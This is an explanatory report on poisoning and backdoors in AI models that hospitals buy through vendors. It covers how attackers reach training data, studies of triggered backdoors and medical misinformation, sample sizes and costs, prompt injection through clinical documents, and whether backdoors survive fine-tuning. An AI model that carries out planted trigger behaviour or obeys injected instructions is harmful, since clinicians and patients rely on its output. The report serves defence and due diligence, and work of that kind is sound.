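# Poisoned AI models and vendor due diligence in healthcare

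## How AI reaches a hospital and what poisoning is

Model poisoning is the deliberate corruption of an AI model by tampering with its training data or the model itself. A poisoned model can work normally almost all the time but do what the attacker wants in the cases they target. In medicine, it could cause a scan to go unread for hours or put a false statement in a patient's record.

Hospitals face this problem mostly through their suppliers, because few of them train models from scratch. They buy products from companies that build on datasets, models and computing services from other organisations. Anyone who corrupts one of those parts may harm patients at a hospital they have never heard of. Here, "hospital" means any healthcare organisation that uses an AI product on patients. The "vendor" is the company that signs the contract with the hospital. An "upstream supplier" is a company or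 project that provides the vendor with data, models or computing, and it usually has no contract with the hospital.

### How much AI hospitals use, and who makes it

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the answers of 2,203 hospitals to a national survey that ran from April to October 2025. After weighting for non-response, they estimate that 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI. They estimate that 77% used generative AI, which composes new text or images, and 69% used predictive AI, which estimates the chance of an event such as sepsis or a missed appointment. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was ambient documentation, in which software records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. AI helped interpret medical images at 55% of hospitals.

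Generative AI spread quickly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI built into their electronic health record (EHR) in 2024. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, since the 77% also counts tools that run outside the EHR. The figures for predictive AI are harder to compare. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reported that 71% of hospitals had it in the EHR in 2024, and Richwine and colleagues give 57% for 2025. These two figures don't establish a decline, because the analyses treat "don't know" answers differently and the 2025 questionnaire asked separately about tools outside the EHR.

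Most of this software comes from outside. Among hospitals that used any AI in 2025, Richwine and colleagues found that 88% had tools from a third-party developer, 75% had tools from the company that makes their EHR, and 51% had self-developed tools (hospitals could report more than one source). Third parties matter most for generative AI, where 85% of users relied on them and only 29% reported self-developed tools. The 51% probably overstates how much hospitals build, because the researchers think "self-developed" mostly means adjustments to commercial models, such as writing instructions for them.

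These numbers have a gap that matters a good deal for poisoning, because the questionnaire asked who developed the tool, not the model. A company that puts another firm's language model in its own software counts as the third-party developer, and the firm that trained the model isn't recorded. The survey therefore gives a decent picture of whom hospitals buy from, but almost none of how many of those products rely on the same few models.

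### Training, weights, fine-tuning and hosted services

A model is, in effect, a very long formula, and its weights are the numbers in that formula. During training, a computer feeds the model an example, compares the output with the desired answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Whatever patterns in the examples help reduce the error end up in the weights, including patterns an attacker put there. A model can learn to recognize pneumonia this way without anyone writing down a rule for what it looks like, and nobody can simply read the learned rule from the weights afterwards.

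Most developers lack the data and computing power to train a large model from scratch. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that many therefore start from a pre-trained model, which another organisation has already trained on broad data and shared. The developer may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Goh and colleagues add that privacy rules in medicine often lead developers to use openly published models that they can run on their own machines. This keeps patient data on site, but developers then rely on weights that strangers may have altered.

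The alternative is a hosted AI service. The model stays on its provider's computers, and customers send it text or images over a network and get the output back. Customers never hold the weights, so they cannot inspect or fingerprint them. The provider may also replace the model while the customer's own product keeps its name and appearance.

### Two products and the contracts behind them

Two invented products illustrate the chain. The first is a chest X-ray triage tool that sorts the radiologists' queue so that suspicious films come first. A volunteer project collects millions of everyday photographs from the web. A university group trains an image model on them and publishes the weights in a public repository. The tool's vendor downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on chest films labeled as showing pneumonia or not. Some of the films come from partner hospitals and some from a public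 medical dataset. The finished tool runs on rented cloud computers.

The hospital's only contract is with the vendor. The vendor has a service agreement with the cloud company and data agreements with its partner hospitals. Its only legal link to the university group is a public licence, which offers no warranty, and the group does not know that the vendor exists. The people whose photographs went into the original collection have no agreement with anyone.

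The other product is a note-writing assistant. It records a consultation, turns the speech into text, adds the vendor's instructions and extracts from the patient's chart, and sends everything to a hosted language model. The model returns a draft note for the clinician to correct and sign. Again the hospital's contract is with the vendor. The vendor has accepted the model provider's terms of service, and the provider has its own arrangements with data suppliers and data centres, none of which the hospital sees. The people who wrote the web pages in the model's training text have no contract with any of these parties.

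These labels describe roles, so a company's label depends on how the hospital buys the product. If the hospital buys the X-ray tool through its EHR company, that company is the vendor and the tool's maker moves one step upstream. If the hospital opens its own account with the language-model provider, that provider is the vendor.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper from the company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), divides the AI supply chain into five layers: hardware, computing infrastructure, the "AI core" (data, algorithm and model), deployment, and the interfaces that people use. It describes pre-trained models and hosted models as grey zones, where control and accountability are unclear. The paper says that organisations that take on a pre-trained model "inherit model behaviour without full understanding or control". In the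 paper's survey, 78% of participants said that their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. This figure is suggestive at best, because only 18 people from 13 organisations answered, and the industries the paper lists do not include health care.

### What counts as poisoning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a poisoning attack as one in which an adversary interferes with a model during training. It calls the attack data poisoning when the adversary controls part of the training data and model poisoning when the adversary controls the model.

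From here on, data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker wants. Weight tampering means deliberately changing a model's weights directly, after training. Weight tampering is narrower than NIST's "model poisoning", which also covers interference with the training process and corrupt updates from a participant when several organisations train a model jointly. Goh and colleagues describe a form of weight tampering in which an attacker edits medical misinformation into an open model's parameters without changing its benchmark scores.

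Some attacks fit both terms. Plexal and GCSCC describe an attacker who takes a public model, fine-tunes it on poisoned data and uploads the result for others to use. The attacker poisoned data, but the vendor receives bad weights, so inspecting the vendor's own dataset would not reveal the attack.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues give a small square of white pixels as an example and cite work that used sunglasses and earrings to fool face recognition. In the X-ray tool, the trigger might be an unusual style of the lead letter that marks the patient's left or right side. The tool would then give a low score to any film with that style of letter, whatever the lungs look like, and score other films sensibly.

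It may seem odd that a model can learn both things at once. Training looks for weights that keep the total error small, and with poisoned examples in the set that total has two parts:

*total error = error on clean examples + error on poisoned examples*

If an attacker mislabels films at random, fitting those films makes the model fit the correctly labeled ones less well, and its accuracy drops. Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary performance measures usually expose this sort of indiscriminate damage. A trigger avoids the conflict. Every poisoned film carries the trigger letter and hardly any clean film does, so one set of weights can fit both groups, and a test on clean films shows nothing wrong.

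The attacker still has to get the trigger into the model's input. According to the NIST taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. Someone in the radiology department could supply the trigger. The attacker could also choose a feature that occurs naturally, which requires no accomplice but makes discovery more likely because the tool will then fail during routine use.

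Poisoning does not always involve a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues also describe targeted poisoning, which changes the output for a few chosen cases, and a variant that affects a whole subgroup, such as films from one kind of patient. The distinction between a subgroup and a set of inputs with a trigger is not very sharp.

Inherited poisoning is a harmful behaviour that someone planted upstream, through data or weights, and that is still present in the product the hospital uses. If the vendor's fine-tuning removes a backdoor from the public image model, the model was still attacked, but the hospital did not inherit the poisoning.

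### One missed pneumonia, several possible causes

Suppose an elderly woman arrives with a fever. Her chest X-ray shows pneumonia in the left lower lung, partly behind the heart. The triage tool gives the X-ray a low score, and a radiologist opens it nine hours later. The failure looks the same to ward staff whatever caused it.

| Cause | What happened before the film reached the queue | Where the fault lies |
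|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone relabelled pneumonia films with an unusual side marker as "normal" in the public medical dataset; her film has that marker | In the weights, through the data; deliberate |
| Weight tampering | An intruder swapped the vendor's finished weights for an altered copy | In the weights; deliberate |
| Biased data | Few training films came from portable bedside machines; she was too ill to stand for the usual one | In the weights, through the data; nobody intended it |
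| Honest error | Tired readers labelled several films like hers as clear | In the weights, through the data; nobody intended it |
| Performance drift | The hospital installed a new X-ray detector, and its films look unlike the training films | In the mismatch between old weights and new inputs |
| Malicious code in a model file | The file that held the weights also held a hidden program, which lowers certain scores after the model has computed them | In the software around the model; deliberate |
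| Prompt injection | In a later version a language model also reads the referral letter, and a line in the letter instructs it to mark the case as routine | In the input; deliberate |

Some of these are fairly easy to tell apart. If an intruder swapped the weights after release, the hospital's file will not match the fingerprint of the file the vendor shipped. With drift, performance tends to fall after an identifiable change, such as the installation of the new detector.

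Data poisoning and biased data are much harder to separate. An investigator might digitally remove the side marker from the woman's film and find that the score jumps. That would show that the tool depends on the marker, but not that anyone planned it. If one partner hospital used that marker and mostly sent films of healthy people, a model could learn that the marker means "normal" without any tampering. The weights could look much the same in both cases. Provenance, the documented origin and handling of the dataset, might distinguish them, because it could show who changed the labels and when.

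Malicious code in a model file is a conventional computer security problem. It needs no training and does not change what the model has learned. The code runs when a computer loads the file, and it can then steal data or alter scores. Plexal and GCSCC list file formats that allow this, and they describe a 2022 incident in which attackers published a package that mimicked a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and stole data from the users who installed it. Vassilev and colleagues blur the distinction between malicious code and poisoning slightly, since one passage describes suppliers adding malicious code to a model as a case of model poisoning. The distinction is still useful because a scan of the file can find a hidden program but will not find harmful behavior stored in the model's weights.

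Like a backdoor, prompt injection depends on something in the input, but it works on a clean model. Vassilev and colleagues explain that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a model may follow hostile text in a document as if it were an instruction. The note-writing assistant is the more exposed of the two products. Goh and colleagues point out that an attacker could hide instructions in clinical notes imported from elsewhere, and they cite an experiment in which instructions placed in text or images made models worse at detecting malignant lesions. An attacker can also fool a clean image model by making tiny changes to the pixels, which NIST calls evasion.

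Sources differ on whether "poisoning" includes tampering with documents that a model looks up while it works. If someone adds a fake treatment guideline to the library that the note-writing assistant searches, Plexal and GCSCC would call the attack data poisoning. It is not poisoning under the definition used here, because nobody changed the training data or the weights. Deleting the guideline solves the problem, whereas deleting a document from the training data would not undo what a model has already learned from it.

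### Two hard cases

Medical misinformation was on the web long before anyone trained a language model on it. Goh and colleagues observe that inaccurate or outdated online material can bias a model's output, much as deliberately planted falsehoods have done in experiments. Suppose a site owner wrote in 2012 that a vitamin cures pneumonia, the page ended up in the hosted model's training text, and the note-writing assistant now drafts a discharge note recommending the vitamin. This is bad data rather than data poisoning, because the site owner was trying to persuade readers, not influence a model. If the same person published the same page today in the hope that a company's web crawler would collect it, that would count as an attack.

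This definition depends on motive, which nobody can see in the data, so it is not much help in cleaning a dataset. A filter that catches the vitamin claim catches it regardless of who wrote it or why. Motive matters more for predicting what comes next. Unlike stray misinformation, a deliberate attack can be hidden behind a trigger and changed when a developer improves the filter. Asking the assistant ordinary questions about pneumonia has a fair chance of exposing the vitamin claim but a much poorer chance of exposing a backdoor.

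The other hard case is a vendor that steers its own product for profit. Suppose the maker of the X-ray tool also sells a service that reads CT scans. It relabels borderline training films as suspicious, and the tool starts sending more patients for CT. Choosing data deliberately does not by itself make this data poisoning, because every developer picks training data to get the behaviour it wants. Poisoning also requires an attacker, and it is not obvious that a company can attack its own product.

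NIST's taxonomy can be read to include a vendor that poisons its own tool. Vassilev and colleagues count suppliers of model technology among the possible attackers, and they describe an integrity attack as interference that makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives". Under this definition, a vendor can poison its own tool if the intended objectives are the ones it stated to the hospital, but not if they are its private ones. The first reading seems better for a buyer, because the hospital paid for a tool that serves the stated purpose and its clinicians rely on it to do so.

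On that reading, the secret relabelling is data poisoning. If the vendor had told the hospital that it had set the tool to over-refer, the same behaviour would be a design choice for the hospital to accept or refuse. If the vendor of the note-writing assistant secretly instructs the hosted model to favour better-paid billing codes, that is deception but not poisoning, because the instruction is not in the model's weights. In both dishonest cases, the vendor has something to hide, yet it is also the hospital's usual source of information about how the product came to behave as it does.

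## Poisoned training data and how little of it is needed

Outsiders can get material into a vendor's training data without the vendor's help or knowledge, because most of that data comes from outside the company, as did the web photographs used to train the chest X-ray tool. Experiments since 2023 indicate that an attacker could plant examples in web collections of this kind, and that a few hundred would be enough to produce some behaviours. Other behaviours seem to require many more.

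### How outsiders' content gets in

The maintainers of many web-scale image datasets publish only web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that some of the addresses will have new owners by then, because website registrations lapse and anyone can buy them. The new owner decides which picture the developer receives. They estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images, for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined. The attacker could change only the pictures, because the captions stay in the published list.

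Wikipedia had a different weakness because its official copies followed a predictable schedule. A false edit made shortly before a copy would stay in that copy even if an editor removed the edit from the live page minutes later.

These findings are now partly out of date. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, who added checks to six of the ten datasets. The checks compare each download with a fingerprint of the original picture, so they also reject pictures that have merely been resized. When the researchers wrote the paper, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

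Later work moved from a few well-known sources to the ordinary web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment under a web page would end up in a language model's training text. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the documents in several large training sets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. On their own copies of the pages, they replaced the comments with poisoned ones and ran the result through the cleaning steps that developers use. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those got past the filters for language and quality:

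*0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13% of pages*

That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in a recent training set (0.067%). The estimate leaves out posts that a moderator or spam filter would have deleted, because the poison replaced existing comments. Advertisements did not work because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers keep.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and other odd strings but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. In medicine, a fluent false claim about a drug is more dangerous than gibberish, because a clinician would notice gibberish at once.

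Medical datasets are harder for an attacker to reach than the open web. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes clinical language models trained on biomedical articles or de-identified patient records. Anyone can post text on the web, but to alter patient records an attacker would need access to a hospital that contributes them or to the shared copy that developers download. However, these datasets are much smaller than the web, and many developers reuse the same ones.

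Contracted labelling gives people access to training data that they would not otherwise have. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less. In the X-ray example, the attacker would be one of the readers whom the vendor pays to mark films as "pneumonia" or "normal".

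Synthetic records are computer-written training examples, often used because real ones are scarce or private. Whoever controls the instructions given to the model that writes them can control what another model learns from them. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) made their poisoned training set this way in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. They gave GPT-4 malicious instructions and summaries of real discharge notes, and it wrote harmful advice for each patient with a plausible clinical reason. Someone who spot-checked the set would have found real patients and fluent medical prose.

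### Medical misinformation in The Pile

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of text for training language models. They first identified which parts of it an outsider could write to if someone collected it again today. In the supplement, they classify court opinions, patent texts, Wikipedia and the PubMed collections of medical papers as stable, though they warn that vandalism of less popular Wikipedia articles may escape notice. They classify Common Crawl, the code-sharing site GitHub and YouTube subtitles as vulnerable. Most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed, but a significant number come from Common Crawl.

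TechSpot reported that the researchers chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to write false articles in the style of research papers, and 50,000 of them cost under $100, according to the supplement. At 5,000 articles per topic, that works out to ten poisoned topics in a field. The rest served as controls.

The team then trained seven language models from scratch, each with 1.3 billion weights, on 31.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per model. One model was trained without false articles. For each of the other six, false articles in one of the three fields supplied either 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens. The lower rate amounted to about 157 million tokens.

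To judge harm, the researchers had clean and poisoned models complete short openings about a medical concept, using randomly chosen synonyms for its name, and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. According to TechSpot, the poisoned models produced more harmful text on the targeted topics and on medical topics that the false articles had not covered.

To find out how little poison was needed, the team trained larger models, with 4 billion weights, on about 100 billion tokens, with vaccines as the target of the misinformation. At the lowest rate, according to the result quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, replacing one million tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 false articles that cost $5 to generate increased harmful content by 4.8%. This presumably means percentage points, because a relative increase of that size would hardly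 show up in a few hundred passages. Carew's summary for clinicians gives the P value as 0.038, not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. The study's best-known number, 0.001%, is therefore based on a modest effect in one dataset, and the evidence that misinformation at 0.5% or 1% makes a model worse is stronger.

The corrupted models' test scores matched those of the clean models. Alber and colleagues used five medical benchmarks with multiple-choice or yes/no/maybe questions, including some from US licensing exams, and two general tests of language understanding. They averaged the results over different orders of the answer choices because models sometimes favour a particular position in the list.

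The researchers tried to fix the poisoned vaccine models by telling them to keep to evidence-based medicine, by supplying a relevant PubMed abstract before each completion, and by training them further on sound medical questions and answers. None of these remedies significantly reduced the harmful output, though the team cautions that models trained to follow instructions might respond better.

The researchers poisoned models they had trained themselves, which are far smaller than the ones hospitals use through hosted services. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, has described the study as injecting misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the experiments involved neither.

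### Checking the output against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also built a screen that checks a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts in which each entry links two concepts by a relation, such as "aspirin – may treat – headache". Their graph had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 entries. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from a passage in the same three-part form. The software then matches the concepts in each claim to the closest ones in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma", and flags the claim if the graph doesn't link them by that relation. A separate step handles negative claims, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", which counts as true because the graph lacks the positive version.

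For whole passages the supplement gives a precision of 80.3% and a recall of 91.9%. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful passages that the screen flagged. F1 combines them:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 ÷ 1.722 = 0.857*

Some secondary accounts, such as *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, give the precision as 81.3%. That would make F1 86.3%, but they also report an F1 of 85.7%. The supplement gives 81.3% as the recall for single claims.

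The supplement also gives an accuracy of 78.1%, meaning that the screen was right about 78.1% of passages overall. If all these figures describe the same test passages, they fix how many of each kind there were. Per 1,000 passages:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (715) | 657 | 58 |
| Harmless (285) | 161 | 124 |

The screen therefore flagged more than half of the harmless passages. Its precision looked good because about seven in ten of the test passages were harmful. If 7% of a hospital's draft notes were harmful and the screen made errors at the same rates, then out of 1,000 notes it would flag 64 harmful ones and about 525 harmless ones. Only one in nine flagged notes would be harmful. The screen probably raises so many false alarms because it treats any true statement missing from the graph as false. A different medical database that the team tried as the reference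 contained only about 11% of the true relationships they tested.

The screen can only check what a passage states. If a poisoned model drafts a discharge note that leaves out a penicillin allergy, the rest of the note may be true, and there is no claim about the allergy to look up. Advice that is sound in general but wrong for the patient would also get through. A wrong dose of the right drug probably would too, because the relations listed in the supplement connect drugs, diseases and tests but don't include amounts.

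Language models don't seem to be reliable at noticing omissions either. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, models had to choose between genuine and altered clinical guidelines. When the alteration concerned safety, such as a missing warning, an ignored allergy or a wrong dose, the models picked the altered version in 2,984 of 5,332 tests (56%). The best model overall identified 78.2% of altered guidelines but fell below 50% on missing warnings and dosing errors. The tampering was in documents that the models consulted, not in their training data, but a second model used to check the first one's output would face much the same task.

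The graph is a possible target too. Alber and colleagues used one that software had compiled from PubMed papers and abstracts. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigates whether an attacker could corrupt such graphs with machine-written text.

### Why 250 documents were enough

Until recently, researchers usually described poisoning as a percentage of the training data, as Alber and colleagues do. That makes large models look fairly safe, because they train on so much text that an attacker would have to place an enormous number of documents to reach even a tiny percentage.

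Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They trained models of every size on roughly 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained some of the smaller sizes on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text, and trained every combination three times. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

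The attack's success was measured by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at the end of training for every model size tested. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents.

The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. What changes between the models is the amount of clean text around them:

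| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

The backdoor worked about as well in the largest model as in the smallest, although the poisoned share of the training data was almost 22 times smaller. If success had depended on that share, the largest model would have needed the same 0.0035% as the smallest, or about 5,400 documents. An attacker did not need more documents to poison a larger model. Souly and colleagues argue that larger models may even be easier to poison, because their training sets draw on more places where someone could leave a document.

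Their figure and the estimate for web comments together give the number of attempts an attacker would need. If 0.13% of attempts reach the training set, 250 successes take about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider numbers of this order feasible with automated posting. However, a developer who rewrites its web text would probably have stopped this particular attack, because synthetic rewriting removed gibberish poison like this.

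Souly and colleagues again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share when they taught a partly trained public model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned two finished models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For the Llama model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. This is relevant to vendors because a large clean dataset may not protect a model from examples poisoned by one dishonest contractor.

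Clean training after the poisoning weakened the effect somewhat. Once the language-switching backdoor was working almost every time, the researchers trained the model for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text only, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. How quickly it fell depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in, but with only three cases to compare, the researchers chose not to draw a rule from them. These experiments did not test whether a backdoor lasts through the full process that turns a raw model into a product.

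The study also provides little evidence about subtle clinical errors. Gibberish, a change of language and compliance with a harmful request are simple behaviours that anyone can recognise. Learning to understate the risk of one drug for patients with kidney disease is more complicated. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more data.

### When clean data pushes back

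Yang and colleagues studied behaviours closer to clinical practice, and they needed a lot more poison. They fine-tuned several models on answers about 1,000 patients from a Boston hospital's intensive care records and tested them on 200 others. The poisoned answers discouraged COVID-19 vaccination, recommended ibuprofen together with warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding) and ordered unnecessary scans. For GPT-4o, the effect was large:

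| Share of test patients for whom GPT-4o recommended… | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| the vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| the dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| an ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| a CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| an X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% |
| an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

Yang and colleagues slightly understate the effect on standard medical benchmarks when they call it negligible. The model with poisoned vaccine answers scored 78.9% on US licensing questions, against 81.9% for its clean counterpart, and the one with poisoned drug advice lost 6.5 points on a test about research abstracts. The model that over-ordered scans did slightly better than its clean counterpart on all three benchmarks. A buyer has no clean counterpart to compare with, so it could not detect differences of this size.

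When the researchers varied the proportion of poisoned answers, harm increased with it. For CT scans and X-rays, harm levelled off only when about 75% of the answers were poisoned, or roughly 750 out of 1,000. They conclude that complex medical tasks need a higher concentration of poison than the simpler tasks in earlier studies.

The apparent contradiction with Souly and colleagues may arise because their backdoors have a trigger and Yang's poison does not. A trigger keeps the poisoned examples from conflicting with the clean ones, so training on more clean text does very little to weaken the association. Without a trigger, a clean answer that recommends the vaccine contradicts a poisoned answer about the same sort of patient, so adding clean answers should weaken the poison's effect. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Yang and colleagues kept the training set the same size throughout,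 so the number and percentage of poisoned answers rose together and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Graf and colleagues provide a little more evidence that the percentage of poisoned data matters, not only the count. They trained models to favour one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna, without any trigger. Their largest model was trained on 20 times as much text as their smallest, so at a fixed percentage its training data also contained 20 times as many poisoned tokens. If only the count mattered, one might expect the bias to grow with model size, but in the newly trained models it stayed about the same. The effect may also have already reached its ceiling, since it was steadiest at the higher poisoning rates.

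The distinction affects how to scale up the vaccine result. TechSpot quotes Alber and colleagues as projecting that a similar attack on the 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times their 2,000 articles for 20 times the text, so the projection assumes a constant percentage. If the count mattered instead, 2,000 might be enough. The higher figure seems more likely for untriggered misinformation about vaccines, because the training data also contains a great deal of accurate writing on the subject. Either number of articles would cost less than $100, so the larger number matters mainly because more articles have to get past the filters.

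Even for triggered behaviours, the number of poisoned examples needed may be only approximately constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured sensitivity to gibberish and to language switching at several points during training, and found that it depends on both model size and how far training has progressed.

### More complex behaviours and medical images

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and turned them into agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. Poisoned text in the original training data taught the models to run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. The poisoned text read like ordinary technical documentation, so a filter has little to catch.

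With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the backdoor survived later training on clean data. When the trigger was a kind of text that could occur naturally in the victim's own files, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, and therefore the same amount of poison, so the larger models were more vulnerable to an identical attack. The largest model's figure fell to 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters, which someone would have to place in front of the agent.

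A rate of 0.1% amounts to 100 million poisoned tokens, over 200 times the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tried rates as low as 0.0005%, where the attack on the largest model still succeeded occasionally. That is 500,000 tokens, close to Souly's amount. The comparison is rough because the models and the measures of success differ, but it suggests that an amount of poison that reliably makes a model produce gibberish is much less reliable at making it perform a complicated action. The largest model Hu and colleagues tested is also small by current standards, so this trend is not a sound basis for estimating a figure for a commercial hosted model.

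Researchers usually still report the poisoning of medical image data as a percentage. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes backdoors in medical imaging as an established research area, but says there is a shortage of detection tools that a hospital's security staff could install and use. *BAPLe++* (2026) tests backdoors in pre-trained medical image models on six public datasets of chest X-rays and tissue slides, one of them for pneumonia. Its poisoning rate of 5% is far higher than 0.00016%, but the experiments adapt each model with only 32 images per class. In a task with two classes, such as "pneumonia" and "normal", 5% of the 64 training images is about three. The attacker would have to mislabel those three images and also add a small patch to the corner of each and faint noise across it.

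## Pre-trained weights and whether poisoning survives fine-tuning

A vendor that downloads a poisoned model rarely sells it unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights and may remove any behaviour someone planted in them. In experiments, whether the planted behaviour survived has varied with the behaviour and the kind of fine-tuning.

### A way to test for inheritance

Poisoning counts as inherited only if the behaviour outlasts the changes that the vendor or the hospital makes to the base model. A few failures on films with the trigger don't establish this, because an unusual mark can confuse an honest model too. A fair test needs two copies of the product, one built on the poisoned base model and the other built in the same way on a clean one. For a backdoor that causes errors, the comparison is:

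*inherited effect = accuracy lost to the trigger in the poisoned copy − accuracy lost to the trigger in the clean copy*

If the result is close to zero, the hospital has not inherited the backdoor. For poisoning without a trigger, researchers compare how often the two copies give the false advice. They can run these tests because they planted the behaviour and know the trigger, but a hospital doesn't have this information.

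Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) ran this test in *BadNets*, one of the earliest studies of backdoors in neural networks. They trained a network to distinguish US stop, speed-limit and warning signs. In some training photographs, they added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to the sign and gave the photograph a randomly chosen wrong label. The trained network correctly classified 86.4% of ordinary signs but only 1.3% of signs with the square.

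They then acted as an unsuspecting developer who wants to recognise Swedish signs. They kept the early layers of the network, which pick out shapes and colours, and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs. For comparison, they did the same with a US network that had not been poisoned.

| The Swedish network's starting point | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on signs with the square | Loss (points) |
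|---|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 |
| Poisoned US network | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| Poisoned network, trigger response multiplied by 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| Poisoned network, trigger response multiplied by 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

The inherited effect of the plain attack is 13.3 − 2.5 = 10.8 points. The backdoor survived, but a trigger that had caused errors in the US network almost every time now caused a moderate number of extra errors. The paper's abstract gives a drop of 25%, which matches the version in which the researchers amplified 20-fold the neurons that respond to the square. On signs with the trigger, that version's accuracy was 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest network's 70.2%. Its accuracy on ordinary signs was 4.4 points below the honest network's.

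Gu and colleagues also examined the networks' neurons and found three groups in the last of the early layers that fired only when the square was present. The same neurons fired in the Swedish network because the developer had not changed them. But the developer had replaced the layers that linked those neurons to a wrong answer. The new layers had not been trained on this signal, so it probably disrupted their answers without favoring any particular one. After this kind of fine-tuning, an attacker who wanted the X-ray tool to call every marked film "normal" might cause errors, but not that specific error.

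### Why fine-tuning may miss a backdoor

Many vendors let every weight change during fine-tuning. A backdoor can survive this too, because of what fine-tuning measures. When the attacker trained the model, the total error had one part for clean examples and another for poisoned examples. The vendor's training has only one part:

*error during fine-tuning = error on the vendor's own examples*

If none of the vendor's chest films contains the trigger letter, fine-tuning neither rewards nor penalises the backdoor, because the tool's response to the trigger never affects the training error. Fine-tuning can then damage the backdoor only by accident, when it alters weights that the backdoor shares with the tool's normal function. Such accidents are less likely with a small dataset, a short training run with small weight updates, or the common practice of changing only a few of the weights.

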